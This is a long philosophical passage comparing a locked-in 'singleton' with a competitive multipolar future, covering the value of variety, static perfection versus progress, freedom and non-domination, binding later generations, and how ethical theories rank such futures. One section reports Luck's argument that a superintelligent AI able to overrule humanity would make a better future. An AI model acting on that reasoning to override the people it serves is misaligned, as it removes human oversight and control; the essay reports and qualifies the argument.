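Forethought illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells stand for types that can have high welfare. Each good thing of one of these types spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A cell that receives total welfare x has value x/(x + 1). A uniform world does best if its single type is in the middle of a side, where its welfare reaches six cells. The table compares such a world with one that divides the same welfare equally among the eight outer types.

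| Total welfare | Value if all of one type | Value if spread over eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| No limit | Approaches 6 | Approaches 9 |

Variety makes almost no difference in the small world, but when total welfare is 60, the varied world could be as good as the uniform one with only about a quarter as much welfare. These figures come from a toy model, though, and nobody knows how many similar lives there would have to be before further ones counted for much less. If that number is more than the universe has room for, variety would hardly matter. One possibility discussed in the draft is that the number runs to trillions of trillions of trillions.

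On the saturation view, a second copy of an experience adds almost as much value as the first, and trivial changes make no real difference once there are very many copies. This differs from the idea that identical experiences count only once, which Bostrom argued against in 2006. If that idea were true, changing the shade of a background object could restore a copy's full value, and the best future might consist of endless lives that differed only in trivial details.

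One drawback of the view is that it makes the value of creating a life depend on what exists elsewhere. Critics of such theories ask why the lives of ancient Egyptians should affect which people we ought to create now. Forethought answers that if trillions of exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed, it would be natural to prefer something new.

### Measuring variety

The economist Martin Weitzman devised a way to measure diversity without deciding how good each thing is. *On Diversity* (1992) calculates a collection's diversity from the dissimilarity between each pair of its members, and *What to Preserve* (1993) applies the method to the world's fifteen species of crane.

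The distance between a member and the rest of its set is its distance from the nearest other member. To calculate the diversity of a set S, take out one member i, find the diversity of the set that remains, and add i's distance from that set. Do this for every member and keep the highest total:

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)].

As a starting figure, we can set the diversity of a single value system at zero. Suppose value systems A and B are at distance 1 from each other, and C is at distance 10 from both. A and B together have a diversity of 1, and adding C raises it to 11. Losing A would reduce the diversity only to 10, because B would remain, while losing C would reduce it to 1. An exact copy of A would be at distance 0 from A and add nothing.

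Weitzman's results for cranes show what this implies for preservation. He put the whooping crane's risk of extinction in the wild within 50 years at 35 per cent and the sandhill crane's at 1 per cent. Yet a small improvement in the sandhill crane's chances would raise expected diversity more than twice as much as the same improvement for the whooping crane, which has four close relatives. Two closely related crowned cranes had risks of 19 and 6 per cent. Expected diversity would rise if the riskier species became 1 percentage point more likely to die out and the safer one 1 point less likely, because the chance of losing both, which have no other close living relatives, would fall from 1.14 to 1 per cent. Similarly, someone who wanted to preserve a variety of values would try hardest to make sure that at least one member of each distinctive family survived.

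The measure doesn't depend on how many members each kind has. The only wild flock of whooping cranes had about 150 birds, but the species counted in full. A singleton that gave each value system one small enclave could therefore achieve the same diversity as one that divided the universe equally among them. The saturation view would rate the enclaves much lower, since a few lives of each kind add little value.

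Distances between values are also harder to measure than distances between crane species, for which Weitzman used differences in DNA. We could compare how the holders of two value systems would use the same resources, or how they would justify what they did. These two measures might give different results, since followers of two religions can disagree about the gods but aim for almost the same way of life.

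### Three tests

Suppose a civilization can fill the universe either with copies of one very happy world or with varied worlds that have 5 per cent less welfare. In the toy model, if the copies' total welfare is 0.6, their value is 0.55 and that of the varied worlds is 0.53, so the copies are slightly better. If the copies' total welfare is 60, the values are 5.5 and 7.7, so the varied worlds are better. The case for variety therefore depends on scale, and the future could be large enough for variety to matter.

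However, even if every world were identical, the people within each one could still differ from one another. A commenter on MacAskill's reply suggests that the best relationships may require such differences. A civilization that cared only about welfare might then have to copy whole communities instead of individuals. The commenter doesn't find it obvious that endless copies of an improved Earth would be worse than a more varied universe. A single Earth contains billions of different lives, so copying it would lose far less variety than copying one person.

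Now imagine adding a civilization that prizes cruelty, at distance 10 from A, B and C. It would raise the combined diversity from 11 to 21, but few people would consider that a reason to create it. Weitzman kept diversity separate from other benefits but allowed both to be counted. A defender of variety could therefore say that the civilization does some good by being different but much more harm through the suffering it causes.

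That answer is less satisfying if there are no victims. Suppose the inhabitants enjoy watching pain that they wrongly believe to be real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*, Chisholm thought that pleasure in another's pain can be worth less than the pleasure alone, even if the pain is imaginary. He called this the defeat of good. The value of variety might be defeated in the same way, so that differences are good only among ways of life that are already worth having.

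Berlin's pluralism allows this restriction, since he thought people could understand a cruel way of life and still condemn it. But somebody has to judge which ways of life qualify. People with different values will disagree about that too, and a locked singleton would make its founders' judgement permanent.

The saturation view raises a similar problem about suffering. MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one that repeats a single torture, though he also considers treating all suffering as one type. *The Reified Referent*, which criticizes the view, warns that valuing variety could widen the range of good and bad experience. That is a danger for anyone who cares more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness.

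The third test compares ten cultures that differ in language, art and family customs but all exist to serve the same god with one culture whose members pursue knowledge, beauty, friendship and adventure as separate ultimate aims. If we count cultures and place each at distance 1 from the others, the ten have a diversity of 9 and the single culture has none. If we count ultimate aims and place them 10 apart, the ten cultures have no diversity and the single culture has 30.

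Weitzman left open which unit to use, since diversity can exist among individuals, species or whole ecosystems. Forethought's draft leans towards counting experiences and similar events instead of whole lives. Counting lives would favour helping people with unusual lives over people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off. If we count experiences, the ten cultures might be more varied despite their shared aim, because their languages and customs would give people different experiences.

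### Variety of lives and variety of values

A singleton with only one ultimate aim could still allow a great variety of lives. If it aimed to create the widest possible range of good lives, it could support monks, explorers, mathematicians and minds unlike any human's. It might even produce more variety than people acting separately. MacAskill suggests that if everyone tried to make their own life as good as possible, they might converge on the same few kinds of life, even if they would all prefer a more varied world. Variety would then be a public good, which everyone wants but nobody has enough reason to provide alone. A singleton could coordinate people to provide it, though independent powers might also do so by agreement.

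The singleton's idea of variety might be too narrow. MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if they were all modelled on human lives. A locked singleton could make that limit permanent. But many powers that all came from Earth might overlook the same possibilities.

The people inside a singleton could also sincerely hold different values. Its monks could believe in their vows while their neighbours thought them foolish. But a locked singleton can't have several independent sets of values with the final say over resources. Some aims seem to need that kind of control, such as leaving a whole galaxy untouched. A singleton devoted to variety might set a galaxy aside, but that decision would still rest on the singleton's own values.

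Two futures could contain exactly the same lives, beliefs and experiences but differ in whether many values govern or only one set does. In the first, a thousand powers with different aims produce those lives, beliefs and experiences. In the second, a single power produces them because it wants variety. If a variety of governing values is good in itself, the first future is better. The examples from Chisholm and MacAskill don't support this conclusion, because they concern paintings, music, joys and lives, which a singleton could supply. People who still prefer the first future may be thinking of freedom, or of protection against the single power's mistakes, but neither makes variety good in itself.

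The value of variety therefore counts most strongly against a singleton locked into one kind of life, and much less against a singleton whose fixed aims include variety. It also counts against a competitive future in which many powers with different aims all fill their galaxies with the same efficient workers.

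## Is a finished perfection better than open-ended change?

A singleton that aimed at variety could keep every known way of life going at once without ever producing a new one. Some people would call this success, since a civilization in the best state it can reach has nothing left to improve. Others think a good future has to keep changing, and they would object to a permanently fixed singleton however good its final state.

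### The finished ideal and its critics

In the *Republic*, Plato argued that a god, being perfect, could change only for the worse. The same reasoning applies to a civilization that has reached the best possible state, but its people could still be active. Aristotle distinguished activities like building a house, which are incomplete until the house is finished, from activities like seeing or enjoying, which are complete at every moment. People in a perfect world could spend their days on complete activities while the world as a whole got neither better nor worse.

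The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz disagreed in *On the Continually Increasing Perfection of the World*, a note he wrote in about 1689. He thought that staying in one state forever, however elevated, would leave him in a stupor, because happiness requires constant progress to new pleasures and new perfections. He compared the universe to a plant that keeps growing towards maturity but never reaches it and never declines. In *Principles of Nature and Grace Based on Reason*, he wrote that even supreme happiness would stay incomplete, because it comes from knowing and loving God, and nobody can know an infinite God entirely.

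In a passage quoted by the scholar Lloyd Strickland, Leibniz says that a quality is a perfection only if it has a highest degree, which excludes number, since there is no greatest number. But he thought only God was unlimited, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Ethics*, so everything else must always fall short of the highest degree.

H. G. Wells (1905), in *A Modern Utopia*, made a similar complaint about politics. He described the utopias written before Darwin as "perfect and static States", where one happy and virtuous generation follows another just like it. His own utopia would be "not static but kinetic", a stage in a long ascent. He also complained that the earlier utopias contain hardly any individuals, only healthy, well-dressed people with no personal distinction. He doubted that anyone had ever wanted to live in Plato's republic.

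The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead went further in *Adventures of Ideas* (1933), where he claimed that a society can't maintain a perfection and must either advance or decay. He argued that a civilization at its height has achieved one type of perfection, which stays fresh as long as people can try variations on it, as medieval builders did with Gothic decoration. When the variations run out, repetition dulls people's appreciation and convention takes over. Whitehead thought this happened to the ancient Greeks once they had achieved their ideal, and that Byzantium and China each spent about a thousand years in a similar state. The Chinese example is weak, since imperial China developed printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass.

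Whitehead also argued on metaphysical grounds that no single state could combine every perfection, because anything that exists is finite and excludes other possibilities. In *Modes of Thought* (1938), he listed "perfection" among the question-begging phrases that people adopt when they believe in a realm of timeless forms.

### Circumstances, knowledge and values

These critics have different kinds of change in mind. A civilization's circumstances change when people write new music or settle new places, and its knowledge changes when they learn something. Its fundamental values change only when people start or stop wanting something for its own sake. An astronomer who values understanding above everything could switch from studying comets to studying galaxies, and abandon every theory her teachers taught her, without changing her fundamental values.

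Leibniz's argument supports changes in circumstances and knowledge. The happy person he describes keeps finding new pleasures and learning more about God, but goes on loving God. A locked singleton could allow all of this.

Wells also argues mainly from the limits of knowledge. He says that each advance reveals new obscurities beneath what looked like solid foundations, and that we can't predict which of our certainties will fall next. Those certainties could include our fundamental values. But if people might be wrong about values, they have reason to keep their values open to correction, not to keep changing them. A civilization that already valued the right things in the right proportions would gain nothing by changing its values, and would be worse off by its own standards.

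Whitehead comes closest to defending change in fundamental values, because he thinks a society that has exhausted one ideal needs another. If some perfections exclude each other, a small society can have them only one after another. But a civilization spread across many galaxies could have them all at once in different places, without anyone changing their values. So the claim that perfections conflict supports variety as much as change. Whitehead could reply that each culture would still stagnate if its ideals never changed, but that depends on whether people can stay interested in the same things indefinitely.

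### Whether interest would run out

Bernard Williams argued in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" that an endless life would eventually stop being worth living. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir of life and reached the age of 342. Everything that could make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She is bored and cold, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thought that people need categorical desires, which give them a reason to go on living. Wanting food or painkillers doesn't count, because someone might want these only on the assumption that they will still be alive. He believed that a person whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of categorical desires. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, she might have no reason to look forward to a life that hardly seemed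 hers.

The founders of a civilization face a similar choice. Their descendants may run out of things that the founders' values make worthwhile if those values are fixed, but the founders may have little reason to care about what follows if they let the values change.

Connie Rosati replied that the danger of boredom depends on the person, since some people seem to find almost everything interesting. Corliss Lamont remarked that he had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it. Other critics point to projects with aims beyond oneself, such as curing diseases, though a civilization with mature technology might finish many of those. It could also remedy boredom in a way no individual can, by continuing to produce new people who had never heard its music.

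Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a "solved world" where human effort has no practical use and people can redesign their own minds. They could edit out boredom, but what they did might still not deserve their interest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. They might delay this by adjusting their standards to notice ever finer differences. Other pleasures stay enjoyable when repeated, and he suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea may be no less valuable than one drunk a century before.

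Bostrom also distinguishes how fast people are developing from the level they have reached. A baby with its first toy xylophone is learning faster, in proportion to what it knows, than a student at a lecture, but the student understands far more. He thinks a society that could develop no further might still resemble a living kaleidoscope, with endless new patterns under fixed rules. In a review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) objects that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh the pleasures of such a society against a loss of meaning.

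Contests might keep people interested indefinitely because, as *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) notes, not everyone can come first, however much control people have over their surroundings. But the Astral Codex Ten review suggests that sport might not survive complete knowledge. If a computer could work out from your genes and training exactly how much weight you would lift, there would be little reason to watch you try.

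The physicist David Deutsch denies that a solved world is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that solutions always lead to new problems, and that people can solve any problem if they have the right knowledge and the laws of physics allow a solution. Knowledge could therefore grow without limit. For him this includes moral knowledge, so on his view a civilization that locked in its values would be keeping values it could still have improved.

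However, a civilization could keep learning forever after it had learned nearly everything important. Mathematicians will never run out of theorems, but the later ones might be less and less interesting. If each century's discoveries were worth half as much as the previous century's, all the discoveries after the first century would together be worth only as much as the first century's.

### Is the climb itself worth something?

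Some philosophers think improvement has value beyond the good things it leads to. Brentano called this the good of progress. He thought a process that goes from worse to better is preferable to one that contains the same goods in reverse order. He also thought it better to combine unlike goods than like ones.

In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), David Velleman compares a life that starts badly and keeps improving with one that starts well and keeps getting worse. The good and bad moments could add up to the same total, yet most people would prefer the improving life. Velleman doesn't think the upward trend alone explains this. Suppose one person learns from years of trouble in her marriage and makes it happy, while another leaves an equally troubled marriage and happens to meet someone better. Even if they are equally happy at every stage, the first seems to have had the better life, because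 her bad years contributed to her later happiness.

It is harder to say that a civilization is better for improving over time than to say this of a life, because different people live through a civilization's bad years and its good ones. Kant found it strange that earlier generations should work on a building in which only the last would live. A civilization's history might still be better as a story if later people learned from earlier mistakes and completed what others had begun. By Velleman's reasoning, though, improvement that came by luck would add much less.

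Comparing two imaginary worlds with equally large populations can test whether improvement has value of its own. In Plateau, quality of life is 100, the highest possible level, in every century. In Ascent, it starts at 50 and rises towards 100 forever without reaching it. Plateau is better in every century, so anyone who prefers Ascent must think improvement adds value beyond what each century contains.

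The 100 already includes any enjoyment people get from making progress. If Leibniz is right that nobody can be happy without moving on to new pleasures, then either people in Plateau move on to new pleasures while their world stays equally good overall, or Plateau is impossible. His argument gives no reason to choose Ascent over a Plateau that could exist.

The ceiling of 100 also matters. A world that gained one point per century without limit would overtake Plateau's level after about 100 centuries and its running total after about 200. We could prefer that world simply because it contained more good. Endless growth may appeal to us partly because we picture this unlimited world instead of Ascent.

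The value the climb would have to add depends on its speed. The table compares a fast version of Ascent, where the gap to 100 halves every century, with a slow one, where the gap in century *n* is 100/(*n* + 1).

| Version of Ascent | Level in the first four centuries | Total shortfall after a million years | Total shortfall if it lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 | 100 | 100 |
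| Slow | 50, 67, 75, 80 | About 880 | No limit |

Plateau's total after a million years is 10,000 × 100, or one million, so both shortfalls are less than 0.1 per cent of that. If the climb itself has even a small value, Ascent could be better over that period.

But if the credit depends on how far the level rises, neither version can earn it for more than 50 points. The fast version would come out ahead if each point gained were worth a little over two units. The slow version would need almost 18 units per point to come out ahead over a million years, and no fixed amount would be enough forever, because its shortfall keeps growing while its rise stays below 50 points.

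Someone could instead add a bonus for every century in which life improves. A tenth of a point per century would put even the slow version ahead. But a century in which life improved by a billionth of a point would then get the same bonus as one in which it improved by ten points, which is hard to believe.

Brentano's principle doesn't settle the choice, because it applies to processes that contain the same goods in a different order, and Ascent contains less good than Plateau. If improvement is given much weight, the founders of a new settlement who could start it at 100 might also have a reason to start it at 50, so that it had room to improve. This consequence is odd, and the people born in the settlement's first century could fairly complain.

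### The physical limit on novelty

Physics may rule out an endless climb anyway. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein argued that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold no more than

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits of information,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a brain-sized object with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about 4 × 10⁴² bits. The number of distinguishable states is 2 raised to that power, which is enormous but finite.

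The same reasoning applies to any region with limited size and energy. Suppose how good a moment is depends only on the region's state at that moment. Each new high point in Ascent then requires a state that has not occurred before, and eventually there would be none left. Life would have to stop improving or get worse. Deutsch has speculated that a civilization might live on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, and keep thinking forever at an ever slower pace. But even with endless energy, a civilization confined to a bounded region would eventually have to repeat itself.

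A real civilization would probably run out of energy long before it ran out of states. If it discovered a new kind of good every thousand years for a trillion years, it would make a billion discoveries, and 30 bits are enough to give each one its own number. But a billion kinds of good may not exist. Nearly every arrangement of atoms would be of no interest to anyone, just as nearly every sequence of letters is gibberish. Bekenstein's limit caps the total number of arrangements, but nobody has a way to count the worthwhile ones. If there are few of them, an open-ended future would also end in repetition, only later than a static one.

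### Progress, decline or drift

A competitive future would keep changing for as long as selection had new variants to work on, but the changes might not be improvements. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that helps to separate the possibilities. Let z be how good a power's aims are and w the factor by which its resources grow over some period. If E is an average weighted by the resources each power starts with, then

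change in average z = Cov(w, z)/E(w) + E(w × Δz)/E(w).

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if powers with better aims tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The other term covers changes in each power's own aims, Δz, such as those from learning.

Suppose two powers start with equal resources. One has aims worth 80 and doesn't grow, while the other has aims worth 40 and grows by 2 per cent in a century. The average, weighted by resources, falls from 60 to about 59.8, although neither power has changed its aims. Both would have to improve their aims by about 0.2 points a century to keep the average steady at first. If growth were unrelated to how good a power's aims were, the average would still rise and fall by chance, which biologists call drift.

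So change under selection is progress only if good aims help powers to grow, or if the powers learn fast enough to make up for the growth of worse ones. Novelty doesn't show which of these is happening. Survival doesn't either, since Whitehead thought that worn-out ways of life could have great survival power even as living that way slowly lost its value.

Wells kept selection in his utopia. He thought a society could make the struggle more orderly and humane, but that some people would still fail. Yet he placed this society in a single world state because he expected new inventions such as the flying machine to favour invaders, and he reasoned that a state strong enough to keep everyone out would be strong enough to rule the world. His utopia was therefore a singleton that kept revising its ideas, and its progress would depend on how well its people could recognise an improvement.

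## Freedom and self-government in each future

A civilization could be varied, rich and always improving while its people had no say in any of it. Whether they would count as free depends on the notion of freedom used. Political philosophers use at least three, and singletons and competitive futures compare differently under each.

### Three notions of freedom

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1959) distinguished negative from positive liberty. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from other people. Someone who can't jump ten feet in the air isn't unfree in this sense, because nobody is stopping them. A person too poor to buy bread is unfree only if other people's arrangements keep them poor, though Berlin allowed that such arrangements could count even if nobody intended the result.

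People have positive liberty to the extent that their lives depend on their own decisions and not on outside forces "of whatever kind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares negative liberty to the number of doors open to someone, and positive liberty to going through the right doors for the right reasons. A community can also have positive liberty, by governing itself. Berlin stressed that having one kind of liberty does not guarantee the other. A liberal-minded despot might let subjects do almost anything they liked, while a democracy might take away many of its citizens' liberties.

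The philosopher Philip Pettit defends freedom as non-domination. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) writes that you are free in a choice to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere in it intentionally without your permission or control. Such a power reduces your freedom even if nobody uses it. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes but could pull on the reins at any moment. His rough test is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference.

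### Life under one power

A benevolent singleton could give people a great deal of freedom from interference. It might control little besides security, as in Bostrom's example of a machine that people hardly notice. It could also stop the strong from coercing the weak, a danger Berlin illustrates by quoting the saying that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows.

Most singletons would do badly on non-domination, because their subjects could never overthrow them. Pettit describes a benevolent despot who protects people so well that none of them can dominate another. The despot could still turn on any of them at will, which Pettit calls public domination.

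The exception is a singleton that its own inhabitants control. If elections and courts constrained every official of a world republic, no ruler would hold unchecked power over the rest. A permanent majority might still dominate a minority, which would have nowhere else to go. Pettit works on the assumption that the world will stay divided into states, but he allows that a world state might serve his ideal better.

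Some philosophers think domination can be worth accepting. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) examines the argument that nobody should want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist, because it would dominate humanity however kindly it behaved. He points out that the same argument would count against wanting a good God to exist. He concludes that people should want the amount of freedom that is best for them, which may be less than the most possible.

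Luck imagines a humanity so corrupted by luxury that it decides to attack alien civilizations before they can become a threat. An AI that could never act against human interests would let the attack happen, while an AI with the power to overrule humans could prevent it. The future with the second AI seems better, even though that AI dominates everyone in it. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy.

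Luck's example assumes that the AI judges correctly, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent. Even if it were, its subjects would have given something up. Berlin similarly argued that sacrificing liberty for equality or justice may be right, but that the sacrifice doesn't become another kind of freedom.

### Life among many powers

In a world with several powers, a dissident persecuted by one may find refuge with another, and a power can refuse to join a project it thinks wrong. Robert Nozick based his account of utopia on communities that people freely join and leave. But people can move only if their own ruler lets them go and another lets them in. If every power were a tyranny that returned the others' fugitives, people would be no freer than under a single tyranny.

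For this reason, Pettit sets two conditions for a world of many states. Each people must control its own state, and no people may be under the unchecked power of another state or any other body, such as a multinational corporation. Competition makes the second condition hard to meet because some powers grow much stronger than others. Laborde and Ronzoni argue in *What is a Free State?* that globalisation already gives states and other organisations new opportunities to dominate states.

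Even among equals, competition can lead to choices that every party regrets, as Alexander argued. Suppose two equally strong powers each decide whether their people will work six hours a day or ten. The longer day gives a power an advantage over a rival that works less, but the advantage disappears if both choose ten hours. The table scores each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Power B works six hours | Power B works ten hours |
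|---|---|---|
| **Power A works six hours** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Power A works ten hours** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B each do better with the longer day, whatever the other does. Both therefore work ten hours and get 2, although both would have preferred to work six and get 3. Foragers who had to take up farming or lose their land may have been in a similar position.

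Neither power has dominated the other, because on Pettit's definition only an agent can dominate, and neither could dictate the other's hours. They have clearly lost positive liberty, because the contest now determines their hours. Whether they have lost negative liberty is less clear and depends on whether a rival's decision to work longer counts as interference. Pettit thinks states are in a similar position. A state that gave up its sovereignty alone would only let another take over its territory, so each is stuck in an order that they all create.

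A singleton could set a six-hour working day for everyone. That power would give humanity as a whole more control over its course, but it wouldn't necessarily give each person more. In a world republic of ten billion voters, each person has one ten-billionth of the vote. If the same people were divided equally among a thousand republics, each person would have a thousand times that share in their own republic, but its voters couldn't settle anything that depended on all the republics, such as the length of the working day.

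Collective control can also become an excuse for overruling people. Berlin described how people come to think of self-mastery as the rule of a "real" or "higher" self over mere impulses, and he noted that defenders of negative liberty sometimes see this idea as tyranny in disguise. A singleton that claimed to be rescuing its citizens from competition could override their actual wishes in the name of what their "real" selves would have chosen.

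### Whether one generation may bind the next

After the revolution of 1688, the English Parliament promised William and Mary the obedience of the English people and their descendants forever. A century later, Edmund Burke cited this promise to deny that the English had a right to choose their own rulers. Thomas Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* that no generation had the right to bind its descendants "to the end of time". He argued that old laws stay valid because the living consent to them by not repealing them when they could. If nobody can repeal a law, leaving it in place doesn't show consent.

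In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, so after 19 years most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be gone. He didn't think a power of repeal was enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation could block a repeal that most people wanted.

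A singleton with values locked in for a million years would outlast Jefferson's 19-year limit on laws more than 52,000 times over. But his rule depends on people dying. If ageing ended, most of the founders might live indefinitely, and their laws would then never expire, even if people born later outnumbered them a million to one. Paine's argument doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether the people now alive could repeal the law.

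In his sceptical reply to Jefferson in 1790, Madison argued that the living owe something for the improvements they inherit, and that some debts, such as those for repelling an invader, benefit people not yet born. He warned that laws with an expiry date would encourage factions and make property insecure. He also thought people could tacitly consent to old laws by not objecting to them. But he held that the dead must not demand more of the living than they have given them.

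A permanent ban on war might meet Madison's condition, because everyone born later would benefit from it. It is much harder to see what benefit could entitle the founders to decide forever how whole galaxies are used. Madison's idea of tacit consent wouldn't justify that decision either if the founders designed descendants who couldn't object.

A defender of the singleton can reply that competition also binds later generations without their consent. People born into a competitive future inherit aims and conditions that nobody chose, and they can't end competitive selection by voting. This is a good reply if freedom means positive liberty, but a weaker one if it means non-domination. Selection isn't an agent and nobody rules through it, whereas the founders of a locked singleton impose their will on everyone who comes later.

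People in a competitive future might also be able to end the competition by treaty, while people in a locked singleton can't undo the lock. A treaty could become impossible, though, once settlers had spread too far apart to coordinate. Paine's objection also applies to many powers that each fix their own descendants' values, since a thousand groups of founders have no more right to do this than one. It doesn't apply to a reflecting singleton, because its living members can still change its aims.

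### The wish to steer all later values

In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith examines why someone might want to control the future so tightly. He describes how "deep atheism", his term for a fundamental mistrust of both nature and bare intelligence, can lead people to want extreme control over the universe.

One of the essays extends this mistrust, starting from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. If those values left out boredom, for example, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever. Two sets of values can agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity, but favour very different worlds when someone with enormous power pursues them to the limit.

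Yudkowsky uses this to argue against letting AIs with the wrong values shape the future, but Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't apply to other people too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the repeated experience. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each find the other's ideal universe nearly worthless. A person's values can also change after they read a book or fall in love. Anyone who followed this reasoning to the end would trust only their present self to decide the whole future.

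Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and he doesn't attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks plenty of people would do far better with the universe than a machine that made paperclips. Much of the danger, in his view, comes from imagining that somebody becomes dictator of everything and then optimises as hard as possible. People have never shared one set of aims, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep them from finding out what each would do with total power. People with good values therefore need enough power to protect those values, but not enough to rule everyone else.

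This weakens one motive for a locked singleton, but it doesn't show that many powers would be safe. Carlsmith grants that AI might upset the balance of power, and that having several powerful agents would be little comfort if all of them were indifferent to human welfare. A more hopeful reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who don't share our values, yet few of us would be better off with 800 million people instead of eight billion. That is a good reason not to fear later generations merely for being different, but it assumes that the newcomers are willing to live and trade with everyone else. The reader accepted that things could go very badly if they were warlike or formed a coalition against us.

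### Is freedom good in itself?

How much this matters depends on whether freedom is good in itself or only for what it leads to. Berlin accused John Stuart Mill of confusing the two. Mill held that interference is bad as such, but he also argued that people need liberty to discover the truth and develop original, independent characters. Berlin thought the evidence was against this second claim. He credited Mill's critic James Fitzjames Stephen with showing that love of truth and fiery individualism grow at least as often in severely disciplined communities, such as the Calvinists of Scotland and New England. If freedom were only a means to such things, a singleton that restricted freedom but produced them by other methods would be no worse for the restriction.

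Suppose one singleton has a ruler who could overrule anybody but never does, while another has citizens who could stop any ruler who tried, and the citizens of both live exactly the same happy lives. The first ruler still dominates the citizens, because domination consists in what a ruler could do. Someone who cares only about happiness would have reason to prefer the second singleton only as insurance against a change of ruler or a change of heart. Someone who cares about satisfying people's preferences would favor the second if the citizens wanted to be their own masters, but a singleton could design citizens who didn't. By Pettit's standard, the second is better whatever the citizens want, because he measures political progress by goods that people can count on even if those in power turn hostile.

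## What different ethical theories say

Ethical theories disagree about most features of the two futures, including whether a ruler's unused power matters. Few favour a singleton or competition in every case, because either can go well or badly, and a single fact about how it goes can reverse a theory's verdict.

### Theories that add up or average wellbeing

Total utilitarians judge a future by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Freedom, variety and the number of powers matter to them only through their effects on that sum. They would tend to favour a singleton that aimed at wellbeing, because it could use the resources that rivals would use up in competition and could stop more efficient beings from outcompeting happy ones. They would probably prefer a multipolar future if the singleton refused to expand. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that we could affect 20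 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that never left the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible total.

Total utilitarians might also prefer competition because it could support enough extra people to raise total welfare, even if each person is much worse off. Many people find this reason hard to accept. Bostrom expected unlimited copying to push average income down to near subsistence. Suppose a singleton limits copying and supports 1 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, while a competitive future supports 100 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. A welfare of zero means a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The table scores these invented futures in four ways, with every score except the average in billions.

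| Scoring method | Singleton: 1 billion people at 80 | Competitive future: 100 billion people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 80 | 100 |
| Average welfare | 80 | 1 |
| Welfare above a critical level of 5 | 75 | −400 |
| Priority to the worse off (square root of each person's welfare) | 8.9 | 100 |

The crowded future has the higher total, so a total utilitarian would prefer it. This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. But if the crowded lives were slightly bad, with a welfare of −1 each, their total would be −100. The total utilitarian's verdict therefore depends heavily on whether life near subsistence would be barely worth living or slightly worse than that.

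Average utilitarians would choose the singleton here. They don't value population size in itself, so a singleton that refused to expand would lose nothing by their standard. Neither would rivals who burned galaxies in a race, unless people's lives became worse. *Average utilitarianism must be correct?* quotes two of Parfit's objections. The average view ranks one person above any number of people with very good lives if that one person's life is slightly better. It also ranks millions of people in torment above one person whose torment is slightly worse.

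The average has to include everyone who ever lives, though, and this brings size back in. Suppose N lives with an average welfare of a exist whatever we do, and a future adds n lives with an average of w. The overall average then changes by

n(w − a)/(N + n).

When N is much larger than n, this is very close to n(w − a)/N, so an average utilitarian would rank futures by n(w − a). That is a critical-level view, which counts only the welfare above some level and subtracts any shortfall below it. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many theories behave like additive ones when the unaffected population is large enough, and they argue that the real unaffected population may be that large. With a background average of 5, the singleton in the example scores 75 and the crowded future scores −400. The two tie at a background average of about 0.2, and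 below that the crowded future wins. Average utilitarians would therefore need to know how well animals, past people and any aliens have lived.

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose the moral value of each person's welfare is its square root. A world where everyone has 49 units of welfare then scores 7 per person, while a world where half the people have 100 and the rest have nothing scores 5, even though its total welfare is slightly higher. Carlsmith doubts that competition would give the strong much reason to be kind to the weak. If he is right, prioritarians would tend to favour a singleton that guaranteed everyone a decent minimum. They would tend to prefer competing civilizations if the singleton were a tyranny with a permanent underclass.

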